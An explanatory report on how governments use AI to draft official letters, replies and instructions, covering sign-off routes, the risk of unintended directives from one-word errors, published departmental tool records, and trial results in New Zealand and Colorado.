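# AI drafting of official government communications: human review, accountability and unintended directives

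## How an official letter or instruction is drafted, approved and sent

Governments have begun to use AI systems to draft letters to the public, replies for ministers to sign, answers to parliament, reports, and instructions to their own staff. Most of these systems are *language models*, programs that produce text by predicting likely continuations of the text a user supplies. An *official communication* is anything sent in the name of a public body or office-holder, and people rely on it when they make decisions. The danger is that such a text orders, promises or permits something that no official intended. Governments usually reply that a person checks every draft before it is sent. Offices checked drafts this way long before they used AI, and the mistakes a check can catch depend on who reads the text, when they read it, and which papers they have with them.

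### A letter's route through a department

When a constituent complains to an MP, the MP may forward the complaint to a minister. According to the Cabinet Office's *Data on responses to correspondence from MPs and Peers in 2025*, British government departments and agencies received 181,927 pieces of correspondence from MPs and peers that year, 31% more than in 2024. They answered 71% of them within the target of 20 working days.

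The UK Border Agency's *Instructions on drafting replies to MPs' Correspondence* cover the whole process, from receiving a letter to sending the reply. The agency handled immigration cases. The document is a draft that was due for review in September 2010, so its details describe past practice. Staff scanned each letter onto a tracking system, and a central section allocated it to a drafting unit within two working days. A unit that thought the letter belonged elsewhere had two more days to return it; after that it had to answer. The draft was due twelve working days after the letter arrived, which left four for signature and dispatch. The central section also decided who would sign. Under the Cabinet Office's *Guide to Handling Correspondence* (2021), ministers generally sign replies to MPs and peers, with exceptions such as the daily business of an agency, and officials answer members of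 the public.

Drafters rarely write a reply from scratch. In Public Digital's *Why the UK Government correspondence system fails citizens* (2026), a former civil servant who drafted about 100 of these replies explains that drafters usually pick relevant bullet points from a script that each policy team keeps and has cleared for public use. The UK Border Agency wanted a director or minister to approve frequently used paragraphs in advance. Under a New Zealand guidance note, *Ministerial Correspondence process*, the adviser searches earlier replies and a "message bank" of standard wording, then asks the responsible manager for a subject expert. Someone with authority has therefore often settled most of the reply's content before the letter arrives. As a result, the reply may not answer the question. In a second article, *The correspondence system is adrift from its purpose*, the same former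 civil servant (Watts, 2026) recalls that junior staff eventually "stop fighting the template and simply use it".

Someone else then checks the draft. At the Border Agency, the checker had to be at least one grade above the drafter, and the agency recommended that a Grade 7, a fairly senior manager, clear anything for a minister. A background note went with the draft so that the person signing could judge it. Practice differs between departments. The Department for Work and Pensions told MPs, in an answer published by the UK Parliament, that a correspondence manager checks the quality of each reply before it goes to the minister. An official quoted by Suzannah Brecknell in *Civil Service World* said that a central unit of 40 people wrote everything at the health department, while policy officials at the Ministry of Defence wrote the replies themselves. Fisheries and Oceans Canada describes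 a similar order in *Ministerial Correspondence Control Unit*, with senior officials vetting the draft before the minister's office reviews and approves it.

*Sign-off* is the step at which a named person approves the text for sending. The *signatory*, the official in whose name it goes out, may have had no part in it until then. Ed Davey, a junior business minister from 2010 to 2012, described this step to the public inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon accounting system. In *First Witness Statement of Rt. Hon Sir Ed Davey*, Davey (2024) recalls that his private office, the civil servants who run a minister's working day, put 20 to 25 draft replies in his papers on a typical night, sometimes without the incoming letters. He generally signed a reply without spending much time on it unless officials had flagged the letter. Another former minister told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024)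 that private secretaries sometimes dealt with letters on the minister's behalf. This practice resembles *delegation*, the legal or administrative grant of an office-holder's power to someone else, but is informal.

Then the reply goes out and a copy goes on file. The Border Agency told its drafting units to put the MP's letter and the reply on the applicant's file, because the tracking system kept scans for only two years plus the current one. An MP's letter normally delayed a person's removal from the country until the agency replied, so sending a reply could allow the removal to go ahead, whatever the reply said.

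An instruction to staff goes through fewer steps. Officials send the minister a submission, a paper that asks for a decision. The private office then passes the minister's decision to the relevant team, as the Institute for Government describes. The instruction is often just an email from a private secretary, a type of document that The National Archives lists among private-office papers. The team has every reason to act on that email and may never see the minister's own words, so if the email misstates the decision, the team carries out the misstated version.

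### Where the language model enters

In most offices the model writes the first draft and the later steps remain in place. The Department for Education's *Correspondence Drafter*, a public record of one such tool, describes how a member of staff pastes the incoming email into the tool, which returns a draft reply. The member of staff then reads the draft, edits it if necessary, copies it into a new email, checks the content again, adds the right address and sends it.

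The tool uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software finds passages in chosen documents and a language model drafts from them. Here, those documents are the department's standard lines, the briefing packs that staff used to search by hand. In a typical system of this kind, the software cuts the documents into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for passages on similar subjects. It converts the incoming email in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest. It then sends those passages and the email to the model, which writes a reply.

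This arrangement is a defence against *hallucination*, in which a language model produces a fluent statement or reference that is false or has no source. This happens because a model picks likely continuations of a text, and a false sentence can be very likely if it sounds like departmental prose. The model is less likely to make this kind of error when it is given the right passage. The Department for Education also built the tool to reply that the information is not in the briefing pack when a query falls outside the topics covered.

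Retrieval can only find what someone has put in the store. In *Assessing the use of CoPilot to enhance Ministerial processes*, Templer and Jackson found that staff at New Zealand's business ministry, who were trying Microsoft's Copilot assistant for ministerial replies, could not access the final signed versions of earlier letters to give it. Stored documents can also be out of date. The file names in the Department for Education's record carry dates from October 2022 to June 2025, and a draft that accurately repeats a superseded brief misinforms the reader even though it contains no hallucination. The model also still rewrites the passage it receives, and may change a small word as it does.

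The department estimated that the old process took about 30 minutes a letter and expected the tool to cut drafting to about one minute. Much of that half hour was spent reading the briefing document. Drafters who had just read the official line were well placed to notice when a letter departed from it, whereas a reviewer who receives a finished draft has to go back to the briefing to check.

A *drafting tool* of this sort only produces text on a screen. Other systems decide cases, such as whether a family qualifies for a payment, and the letter reports the result. If the result is wrong, proofreading the letter will not help, because the letter reports it correctly. An *agent* is an AI system that can act through other software, for example by sending an email or submitting a form. All three can use the same language model. The important difference for human review is whether the software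 can send anything or take other action before a person has approved the text.

### When a sentence becomes an order

An official communication is a *directive* when an authorised source tells someone to do or stop doing something and the recipient has reason to obey. A hoaxer's email ordering a school to close is not a directive because the sender has no authority, though the school may obey it until someone checks. A minister's letter of congratulation is not a directive either, because it does not tell the recipient to do anything. The reason to obey need not be legal. A head teacher will usually follow a letter from the department that funds her school, even where a court might later hold that the letter was not legally binding.

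In an invented example, a head teacher asks whether she can give a neighbouring school the tablet computers that her school bought under a grant scheme that has since closed. The approved line is "Schools may keep equipment bought under the scheme", but the model writes "Schools must keep equipment bought under the scheme". This turns her choice into a duty, so she calls off the gift and goes on storing and insuring forty ageing tablets. The draft names the right scheme, uses the right tone and is based on the right passage. Retrieval offers little protection against this error, because the two sentences differ by only one word and any measure of similar subject matter will probably rate them as close.

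The opposite mistake, writing "may" instead of "must", gives permission that nobody approved. A promise can do as much damage as an order. If the draft adds that the department will replace any tablet that breaks, the school may plan around that. Departments knew about this risk well before AI. The Border Agency told drafters not to give any assurance about what it would do when they answered an allegation about an applicant.

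An *unintended directive* is a directive, or a commitment with similar effect, whose content no authorised official meant to issue. The quality of the instruction is irrelevant, so a sensible order that nobody decided on counts as unintended, while a foolish one that the minister wanted does not.

### Five ways it can happen

The simplest way for an unintended directive to go out is for a reviewer to read a wrong sentence and miss the error. A second official's check should catch it, but only if that official compares the verbs with those in the approved line. People also tend to check a machine's output less carefully than a colleague's work, a tendency called automation bias. The civil-service handbook *Working with Ministers*, which was not written with AI in mind, warns that drafters who reword a colleague's contribution can easily change its meaning by accident, so the more they reword,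 the more important it is to clear the final text with that colleague. A language model routinely rewords text, so by this rule its drafts should go back to the policy team responsible for the line. In the Department for Education's process, correspondence staff check the drafts, and policy teams can report any problems they find.

A text can also go out because the signatory approved it without reading it, or after barely reading it. Davey's evidence suggests that a signature adds less scrutiny than it seems to, because a signatory with two dozen letters a night relies on the officials below. If those officials expect the minister to catch mistakes, nobody has read the letter closely. A signatory could check the draft against a background note and the original letter, but someone has to mark the few letters that need this check.

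Even when every reader checks a draft properly, the wrong text can be sent, or the right text can go to the wrong person. Staff at the Department for Education copy drafts from one window into another, which leaves room for both mistakes. Some paper procedures did too. For example, the Border Agency occasionally sent an MP two replies together, one in confidence and one to pass on to the constituent, and mixing them up would have disclosed what the agency meant to withhold. The check at dispatch should catch these mistakes if it compares the outgoing text with the approved text as well as checking the address. *Working with Ministers* also encourages drafters to compare the signed reply with their own draft. The handbook recommends this as a way to learn, but it would also reveal that the wrong version had been sent, though only afterwards.

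Unlike a drafting tool, an AI agent can send a letter that nobody has approved. To prevent this, sign-off has to be built into the software, so that it cannot send a letter until a named person has released that letter. A written rule telling staff to check first is weaker. Templer and Jackson recommend mandatory sign-off for every AI-drafted letter before it leaves the ministry, with a checklist of factual accuracy, policy alignment, tone and portfolio scope. No item on the checklist covers what a letter obliges people to do, so a reviewer would have to catch the "must" in the tablet letter under policy alignment. The ministry has scheduled tests of an "end to end agentic model" for ministerial correspondence from November 2026, so how sign-off works is a practical matter.

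In the fifth case, which is harder to classify, an official with no view on a question reads a draft that answers it, finds the answer reasonable and signs. By the definition above, this is probably not an unintended directive, since the official meant to send those words. But nobody weighed the question before the draft was written. *Working with Ministers* suggests that a submission list three or four options, always including doing nothing, with the case for and against each, whereas a draft letter offers only one answer.

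Davey's evidence describes a similar case that did not involve AI. In May 2010 Alan Bates, who spoke for sub-postmasters in dispute with the Post Office over Horizon, wrote to ask for a meeting. Officials drafted a refusal. Davey does not remember Bates's letter and doubts that he saw it; he believes he read the draft quickly and signed it on their advice. When Bates wrote again in July, officials showed Davey the letter and asked what he wanted to do, and he chose to meet Bates. The way officials put the request to him may have affected his answer, but the second letter was also angrier and gave concrete examples, and Davey attributes his decision to that anger and the seriousness of the concerns.

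A careful reviewer cannot fix this, because the draft may contain no errors. Staff should catch the problem at allocation. Whoever first handles the letter has to notice that no approved line covers the question and send it to someone who can decide the answer before a person or software starts drafting. The Department for Education's "not available" message partly helps, because it appears when a query falls outside the topics in the briefing packs, but a new question on a topic they cover could still get a fluent answer.

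## What governments disclose about the drafting tools they use

British departments describe their algorithmic tools in public records that follow a common template. The template covers who owns a tool, which model it uses, how staff review its output and what could go wrong. The Department for Education, the Crown Prosecution Service and the Foreign Office have each published a record of a tool for handling official letters. Each department fills in its own record, and the template has no field for an independent check of the entries.

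### A drafter in testing at the Department for Education

The Department for Education published its record of the Correspondence Drafter, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, in December 2025. The department receives about 1,000 external queries a month that need an answer, and it expects the finished tool to handle 800 of them. The version described in the record searched only four briefing documents, and drafting teams had not yet tested it. The finished tool would search about 400 documents, each between 20 and 200 pages long.

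Good results with four briefs would be weak evidence that the software would be accurate with 400. If the four briefs cover apprenticeships, behaviour, free schools and admissions, a question about admissions has one obvious source. Among 400, several briefs may mention admissions, some of them older than others, and the software has to pick the passage that gives the current policy.

The department's estimate that each letter takes one minute instead of 30 leaves out the time staff spend on the two checks that follow. Cutting 29 minutes from each of 800 letters a month would save about 387 hours. If a proper check against the briefing takes ten minutes, the saving falls to about 253 hours. A manager with a savings target therefore has a reason to want quick reviews.

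The department tested accuracy by comparing the tool's drafts with expected answers, but it does not publish the results. It planned to ask drafting teams to assess accuracy later. It rates the risk as low and names two specific risks, hallucination and "human reliance". On the second, it says that the information in the briefing packs is already public and that staff can go back to the manual process if they cannot access the tool. This would help if "reliance" meant depending on software that might break down. It does not address reviewers who trust a fluent draft too much, because a letter can misstate a policy even when the policy is public.

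According to the record, recipients can challenge a letter only by replying to the department with further questions. This helps only those who suspect a mistake. The head teacher in the earlier example, whose letter says that she "must" keep the tablets, has no reason to suspect one.

In early 2026 the department told the trade newspaper Schools Week that the tool would support some types of public correspondence from early that year. The newspaper's *DfE plans to use AI to help answer your emails* said it was unclear whether that included formal complaints. The department also said its existing use of AI for public enquiries had already made responses faster, but gave no figures. It may have meant another tool, or have tested this one after completing the record. Jen Persson, director of the campaign group Defend Digital Me, told Schools Week that "time and effort are rarely reduced in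 drafting correspondence". She gave no measurements either, and said independent research was still to come.

### Why the record names no supplier

The template has a field for whether an external supplier was involved, and the Department for Education answered "No". Yet Made Tech, a technology company, presents the Correspondence Drafter as its own client work. It says it joined a "blended" team of department developers, infrastructure specialists and user researchers, provided technical architecture expertise, and helped move the tool from a prototype to a private beta, a test version open to selected users.

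Neither the department nor Made Tech explains the mismatch. The department may have taken the question to be about who sold it a finished product, and counted contractors as part of its own team. A later answer in the record gives this reading some support, because it names OpenAI and Microsoft as the providers of the model, so "No" cannot mean that no outside company contributed. Alternatively, the person who filled in the form may simply have left Made Tech out. The other two departments did name the companies that developed their tools.

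The omission would matter if the tool's design caused an error in a letter. Suppose the software splits a briefing document into passages, with a rule at the end of one and its exception at the start of the next. A draft could then state the rule without the exception, and the people best able to explain why might work for a company that the public record does not mention.

Made Tech also describes a step that is missing from the record, in which the drafter selects "the relevant AI assistant" before entering an enquiry. This choice presumably determines which briefing material the tool searches, so a wrong choice could produce a well-sourced answer to a different question. Made Tech reports positive user feedback and a significant cut in drafting time during testing, again without figures. Because the company sells this kind of work, its account is better evidence of how the tool operates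 than of how well it performs.

### Templates and layers of approval at the Crown Prosecution Service

The Crown Prosecution Service's *Correspondence Drafting Tool*, a record from August 2025, describes a more restricted use of a language model. The service brings criminal prosecutions in England and Wales and sends many letters and emails each day to people involved in its cases. Staff used to write them in Microsoft Word and copy details across by hand, which could introduce errors. The tool fills in a template with details from the case management system. Fixed rules determine the template where possible, and otherwise GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, selects it. GPT-4 also turns complex legal language into plainer English. Staff then edit, review and approve the letter through an automated workflow.

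When the service completed the record, 30 people were using the tool and had made 230 requests. Across those requests, the model had read about 424,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and written just under 20,000. It wrote an average of 86 tokens per request, or roughly 65 English words, so it was usually producing something closer to a short paragraph than a whole letter. The template and the case file presumably supplied most of the rest of the letter.

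A model that writes less has fewer chances to invent things. But putting legal language into plain English can still change a "may" to a "must" in sentences that tell people what they have to do. Using the wrong template could also misstate those requirements even if every name and date in the letter was correct, and a reviewer who checked only those details would approve it.

The service relies on "multi-layer" review to catch such errors. It does not say how many people read each letter or whether they compare it with the case file. Extra layers help only if each reader does some independent checking, and Davey's evidence suggests that readers do not always do so.

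Once a letter is final, the tool deletes the data it used. This protects sensitive information about people in criminal cases and is separate from any duty to keep the letter itself. But unless someone has saved the first draft elsewhere, nobody can later find out what the model wrote and what the reviewers changed. The office then lacks part of the *audit trail*, the stored record of the request, draft, edits, approver and text sent. The service says it carries out regular audits and management checks, but it doesn't publish the results.

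Under the heading for what the model produces, the service wrote that the correspondence "is accurate and of high quality", but this describes what the service wants from the tool. The service compared the tool with the manual process and collected comments from users, but it gives no scores. It is unclear which model the comparison covered, since most of the record refers to GPT-4 while the usage figures refer to GPT-4o, and results for one may not hold for the other.

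Both departments could find out how much staff change the drafts. Education staff finish their letters in a separate email program, so someone would have to match each draft with the email that went out. The prosecutors draft, edit and approve inside one tool, which could count the changes before deleting the data. The count alone would be hard to interpret, because if reviewers change very little, the drafts may be good or the reviewers may be skimming them. It would be more useful for a second person to check a sample of first drafts carefully against the approved sources, list the errors, and see how many the original reviewers had corrected.

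### Accuracy figures from the Foreign Office

The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) uses AI at an earlier stage, to sort incoming mail. The FCDO's *Correspondence Triage* describes a tool that has handled an average of 30,540 emails a month since March 2024. The tool identifies each email's subject and the minister addressed, and determines whether the email should go to another department, receive a standard reply or enter the case system. The FCDO stresses that the tool "does not write responses" and that its employees prepare, sign off and release every reply.

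A sorting tool can affect what a person is told. The FCDO's tool may suggest a standard reply for repeat enquiries such as petitions. If someone asks a different question about the same subject as a petition, and staff accept the suggestion, that person receives approved wording that does not answer the question. Staff who check only the text of the reply could miss the problem, because every sentence may be correct.

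Unlike the other two departments, the FCDO publishes accuracy figures. Its current email classifier chooses the right category about 60% of the time, compared with about 34% when the FCDO evaluated the old one. The same record gives an accuracy of 73% for an earlier classifier with almost the same name. If this was the old classifier, its accuracy was far lower in the FCDO's later evaluation than in its original test. The record does not explain the gap, but one plausible cause is that the training examples were anonymised emails cut down to the part that showed the category, whereas real emails are longer and less focused.

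If 60% held across the whole mailbox, staff would have about 12,000 wrongly categorised emails to correct each month. The staff member who receives an email can overwrite the tool's choice, and the FCDO says that people review all emails after sorting. It does not report how often staff overwrite a choice or how many mistakes they miss, so the published numbers measure the software's performance but not that of the human check.

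Sorting emails is easier to score than drafting letters, because an email has a right category, while a letter can be wrong in many ways. Still, scoring letters would take little staff time. If a careful reading took ten minutes, one person could check 50 of the Department for Education's drafts each month in a little over eight hours.

### Assist and Gennai

Two larger platforms support many kinds of writing. The first, Assist, is a British tool for government communicators. *Government Communication Service Assist* (2026), an entry in the OECD's collection of AI policies, explains that officials built it in-house and launched it in April 2025. Users choose from prepared prompts to produce ideas and first drafts or to review existing work. More than 90% of the 6,500 government communicators use it, across 210 organisations. An error in a public announcement can reach far more people than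 an error in a letter. A wrong deadline in a notice, for instance, could lead thousands of people to renew a document unnecessarily.

According to the OECD entry, Assist saves the average user about three hours a week and should save £5.5 million a year. These figures are consistent only if "user" is defined narrowly. If 90% of the communicators each saved three hours a week for 46 weeks, each hour saved would be worth less than £7, which is below the minimum wage. The entry also reports that a little over 30% of users log in each week. If only they save the three hours, each hour is worth about £20, which is more plausible. The 90% adoption figure probably includes many people who rarely open the tool.

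Communicators must complete a training course before they get access to Assist, a safeguard that many workplace tools lack. But the entry reports that just over 70% of potential users have completed the course, which is hard to reconcile with more than 90% of the profession using the tool. The two percentages may come from different dates or use different definitions of who counts. The entry also reports that 88% of surveyed users apply the tool's output in their work, but not how much they change it first or how often they find something wrong.

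The best-known application on Japan's platform, GENAI, drafts answers for ministers to give in the Diet, the national parliament. Members submit questions in advance, and officials have little time to write answers that agree with the government's earlier positions. The most detailed account in English comes from Apolitical, a learning network for public servants, which acknowledges using AI to help write it. According to this account, the application analyses the question, searches past answers and supporting documents, drafts a reply, predicts follow-up questions and checks the draft for contradictions.

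Consistency with past answers is valuable in parliament, where a careless sentence can commit a government. But when the stored answers are out of date, a draft that repeats the old policy will pass the check for contradictions, so the official who reviews it has to know that the policy has changed. Apolitical describes in detail what the software does but says little about who approves an answer, beyond the expectation that each ministry will set up its own oversight under a Chief AI Officer.

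Japan's Digital Agency began using the platform in its own offices in May 2025. A larger pilot started in May 2026 with about 100,000 employees, and the agency aims to reach about 180,000 across 39 national bodies by March 2027. In a survey during the first phase, about 80% of participating staff felt that the platform had helped their work. Apolitical notes that there are no measured gains across government yet, so the figures so far cover only access and early users' opinions.

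### The Pentagon's five-hour report

In December 2025, the US Department of Defense launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial language models, starting with Google's Gemini. The department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Use has grown quickly. The latest figure, reported in September 2026, is more than 2 million users in one week, in a department of about 3.5 million people (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

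The best-known claim about the platform's benefits is that it cut the work on a report to Congress from 200 hours to five. The claim comes from a public conversation with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, on 12 June 2026. The Hudson Institute, the think tank that hosted the conversation, published a transcript. As an example of what staff could do with the platform, Michael said they could load the relevant papers and have it draft an annual report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time, "and do it in five hours". He did not identify a report, explain how anyone had measured the time, or say whether the five hours included checking the draft.

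The figure is therefore better read as an illustration than as a finding. Rogelberg (2026) covered the remark for *Fortune* in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* and wrote that the quality of the work was still uncertain. The department did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. It would have plenty of material for a proper test, since Rogelberg notes that Congress required about 1,400 reports from it in 2020.

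Another official, Jacob Glassman, told a similar story at a conference in April. He had asked a short-staffed team to use GenAI.mil for a report to Congress, and about a week later the team told him it was the best report they had written in five years. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) adds that Glassman did not name the report. Unlike Michael's example, this is a real case, but the team was judging its own work. Glassman also said there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the efficiency gains, and compared measuring them to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with computers.

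When the interviewer asked Michael about hallucinations, he pointed to written policies and an hour-long training session that 50,000 people had taken. He put the number of daily users at 1.5 million at the time, so about one in 30 had done the session. Britain's communicators, by contrast, cannot open Assist without training. Michael also compared the risks to those of a web browser, for which the department also has rules. The comparison works for staff who look up things they should not, but it is less helpful for drafting, because a language model writes new sentences that the department sends out as its own, while a browser shows pages written by others.

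According to Glassman, users had also built 100,000 agents on the platform within about two weeks. He did not say what the agents could do, so the total does not show how many, if any, could send a message without an official's approval.

### Memos, cables and orders

All three British records deal with mail between a department and people outside it. There is much less evidence about the use of AI to draft instructions to staff. *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, an article on the consumer technology site BGR, reports that some GenAI.mil users praise the tool for writing memos and award packages, while some officials worry about hallucinations. The article does not distinguish between memos that are harmless summaries and memos that give orders to a whole unit.

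The US government's inventories of AI use give a broader but less precise picture. Rogelberg reports that the Office of Management and Budget, which collects them, disclosed more than 3,600 active or planned uses for 2025, 70% more than the year before. The total covers very different systems, including one that the Federal Bureau of Prisons is developing to assess new inmates' potential for misconduct. It does not measure how many official texts began as AI drafts, since a tool with ten users can count as one use, just as a tool with a million can.

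Anyone searching newer US government documents for such tools also needs to search for "super intelligence". On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that US government documents would use this term instead of "artificial intelligence". Soon afterwards Michael Drager, a senior State Department official, emailed staff in the bureau that deals with international organisations, telling them to change all references in the bureau's "documents and positions", according to *US diplomats told to say ‘super intelligence’*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News. In October an internal cable extended the change to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but exempted legal language and historical records, as DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*.

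Both instructions show how much the meaning of an internal directive can depend on a few words, though neither is evidence that AI drafts diplomatic cables. Taken literally, "all references" would include the titles of laws and quotations from older agreements, which the later cable exempted. Any drafting tool that works from stored documents would also tend to keep using the old term until someone updated the documents or told the tool to use the new one.

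Military orders carry the highest stakes because soldiers are legally required to obey lawful ones. In the Hudson Institute conversation, Michael described producing "orders in a conflict" as taking several weeks and a great deal of paper, and he asked how the department could do it in an hour. He presented this as a goal of the Pentagon's AI strategy, without claiming that the department had achieved it, and did not specify which parts of an order a model would write. Later he said that the military would use AI within the existing chain of command to improve human judgement. This establishes who would have the authority to issue an order, but not how long that person would have to read it. Officers presumably spend some of those weeks checking one another's work, which would have to fit into the hour along with everything else.

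## Trials of AI drafting in government offices

Several governments have tested AI drafting tools with their own staff and published the results. Most trials used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, and relied on staff estimates of the time saved. In New Zealand and the US state of Colorado, specialists also judged the drafts, so those two trials are better evidence of quality.

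### Ministerial replies in New Zealand

New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) worked with Victoria University of Wellington on a trial of Copilot for reply letters that ministers sign. The project page on the university's Policy Hub, *Artificial Intelligence*, gave the end of March 2026 as the completion date. Templer and Jackson found that officials were already using Copilot widely for these letters, but that methods and skill varied between teams and individuals.

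The project team developed three ways of instructing Copilot and tested them on 30 cases. The best one told it who was writing and why, and set the tone, structure, length and limits of the reply. Seven people then used that method in a workshop to answer letters of three levels of difficulty. A simple letter asked a routine question that the ministry had answered before, or needed only an acknowledgement. A moderate one needed a tailored reply based on existing policy, and a difficult one needed new thinking or careful wording, for example because the subject was politically sensitive.

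Four participants had supporting documents, such as earlier letters, policy papers and references to legislation. The other three did not. Experts and managers gave each draft up to five points for each of six criteria: quality, relevance, accuracy, tone, policy alignment and completeness. Templer and Jackson published the individual totals, which give these averages out of 30:

| Letter | With documents | Without documents | Difference |
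|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 28.3 | 18.0 | 10.3 |
| Moderate | 27.0 | 24.3 | 2.7 |
| Difficult | 24.3 | 23.3 | 1.0 |

Documents seem to help Copilot most with simple letters, probably because an earlier reply already contains the right answer to a routine question. Without that reply, Copilot's answer is a guess. Difficult letters may need a decision that no stored document contains, and Templer and Jackson concluded that a person had to guide Copilot through them.

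Seven people are too few to settle this. On simple letters, the lowest score with documents was 26 and the highest without them was 22. If documents made no difference and the team had assigned people to the groups at random, everyone with documents would outscore everyone without them about once in 35 trials. That is fairly strong evidence for such a small test, but the participants also differed in their experience of AI and their knowledge of the subject, and the published scores are not linked to either. The evidence is weaker for difficult letters. One of the four people with documents has no score, and leaving out the lowest scorer of the remaining three would raise that group's average from 24.3 to 27.

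Templer and Jackson advise the ministry to put training in AI ahead of training in writing, because experience with AI was the stronger predictor of a good draft. They may be right, but the scores leave out the participants' experience, so nobody can use them to check this. All seven participants used Copilot, so the scores also do not show whether its drafts were better or worse than letters written in the usual way.

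Templer and Jackson report that every simple or moderate draft produced with documents was ready for sign-off, including one that scored 22. A draft can also score well despite a serious mistake. One with full marks on five criteria and none for accuracy would score 25, which is above both groups' averages for difficult letters. The head teacher's letter with "must" in place of "may" would probably lose a few points for accuracy and policy alignment but still look like a good draft.

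Using Copilot with the chosen prompts reportedly made drafting four to ten times faster. Templer and Jackson call this figure anecdotal, and it covers only the time to draft a reply, not the time someone else spends checking it.

### Refusals and the review checklist

Staff interviewed about the existing process before the workshop said that Copilot helped with a sympathetic tone but was "less good at saying 'no'". Ministers often refuse requests, and a refusal that is too soft can be taken as a commitment.

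Suppose a community group asks a ministry for money to repair its hall, and the ministry has decided not to pay. A sympathetic draft might say that the minister understands how much the hall matters and "will keep the request under consideration". Nobody has agreed to consider it further, but the group may now wait for an answer before it looks for money elsewhere. A reviewer who checks the hall's name, the repair costs and the description of the fund will find no errors.

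Assessors at the workshop did not score refusals separately, so the interviewees' remark is still an untested impression. The scoring may even have favoured soft refusals, since assessors looked for an empathetic tone as well as a formal and measured one. They could have marked down an invented promise under policy alignment, or under completeness, where unnecessary additions lost marks.

Templer and Jackson want reviewers to check AI-drafted letters for factual accuracy, policy alignment, tone and portfolio scope (whether the reply stays within the minister's responsibilities) before signing them off. Their checklist omits relevance and completeness, which are on the assessors' list, so a letter could pass all four checks without answering the question. It also omits commitments. To check these, a reviewer could underline every instruction, permission and promise in the letter, then find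 the approved source for each.

The project also recommends reassigning the drafting to correspondence staff who are not experts in the subject. They would send each draft, with the incoming letter, to a subject expert for sign-off. The expert would at least see the original letter, which Davey sometimes did not. But the process would involve far fewer people, and Templer and Jackson credit the ministry's current checks with keeping the quality of replies high. If the expert is in a hurry, there may be nobody else who knows the policy well enough to notice a mistake.

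Some interviewees worried about where future experts would come from, because analysts learn a policy area partly by drafting replies about it. The project recommends that staff new to ministerial letters have limited use of Copilot at first. MBIE is now extending the approach to more ministers' portfolios, with a kit of prompts and approved material for each, and plans to test AI agents later.

### Questions for benefit claimants in Colorado

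Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran a more rigorous trial with the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labour department, described in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*. It concerned unemployment insurance, which pays people who have lost a job through no fault of their own. When a claimant and a former employer disagree about what happened, an official called an adjudicator sends one or both of them written questions. Many adjudicators keep their own question banks to copy from and adapt.

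The researchers built a tool that suggests topics to ask about and then drafts the questions. They trained it on 46,000 examples based on the work of adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced. Because claims contain sensitive information, they ran everything inside the state's secure system, using a small version of Meta's Llama 3. That model family dates from 2024, and current models are much stronger, so the results are better evidence of how staff work with drafts than of how good a draft can now be.

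Eight adjudicators worked in a sandbox, a test system that used real past claims but sent nothing to claimants. They handled about ten claims a week, alternating weeks with and without the tool, and the researchers randomised who started with it. Each of the 200 claims went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without, and the system recorded how long each adjudicator took. Six quality-assurance staff and managers then compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the one they would rather send.

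The tool saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that chance could easily explain. Adjudicators handled some easy claims faster, but on complex ones, editing the draft used up the time it had saved. The quality reviewers had no clear preference between questionnaires written with and without the tool. With only eight adjudicators, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, though probably not the fourfold or greater saving that people reported in New Zealand.

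All eight adjudicators rated the tool very or somewhat useful, and half thought it saved them time. Trials that rely on users' estimates like these should be treated with caution, because a tool can make work feel easier, for instance by providing a first draft, without making it quicker.

Magesh and colleagues also compared the model's unedited drafts with the questionnaires that the department had sent when it first handled these claims. Reviewers preferred the drafts in 54% of comparisons and the old questionnaires in 31%, with the rest tied. This comparison covered only 90 pairs and fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Reviewers also preferred what adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the old questionnaires, by 56% to 26%. An office that compared only its new AI drafts with its old letters would therefore have credited the software with an improvement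 that its staff could make unaided.

The researchers offer three explanations for the difference between the sandbox and ordinary work. The adjudicators in the trial may have been more skilled than average, since managers helped to choose them. They had no backlog to clear, and their screen put the relevant information in one place. They may also have taken more care because they knew someone was studying them (a Hawthorne effect). The trial cannot separate these explanations, because the "ordinary work" consisted of old questionnaires and nobody used the tool on live claims.

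Magesh and colleagues expect the tool to improve quality in practice, especially when claims surge and an agency has to hire inexperienced staff. That is plausible, but it depends on how well adjudicators edit the drafts under pressure. In the trial, they sent the draft unchanged only 22% of the time and almost never discarded it. Reviewers strongly preferred the edited questionnaires to the model's own, so the edits clearly helped. Adjudicators with a long queue would have less time to edit, and the trial did not measure how much quality would fall without those edits.

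This is still some of the best evidence that a person can improve an AI draft of an official text. The adjudicators had the claim in front of them, knew the law and had time to think. But the reviewers only judged which questionnaire was better overall. They did not count the errors in the drafts or how many the adjudicators corrected, so the share of errors the adjudicators missed is unknown. The experiments in the next section examine that question.

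Questionnaires written with the tool were also slightly longer, averaging 4.3 questions instead of 3.8. Claimants and employers have good reason to answer, so each extra question gives them more to do. Some of the additions were probably valuable. Two adjudicators said the tool often helped them find topics they might have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the questionnaires these two wrote with it. The researchers suggest that the tool may help less experienced staff most. But they grouped people by their answers to a survey after the trial, and two people are too few to support a general rule.

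### What Copilot users reported

The other trials were much larger, but they mostly measured what users believed. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes the largest British trial, which gave Copilot to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations from the end of September to December 2024. In a survey with 7,115 responses, users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. They reported the largest saving of any task, 24 minutes, for drafting documents.

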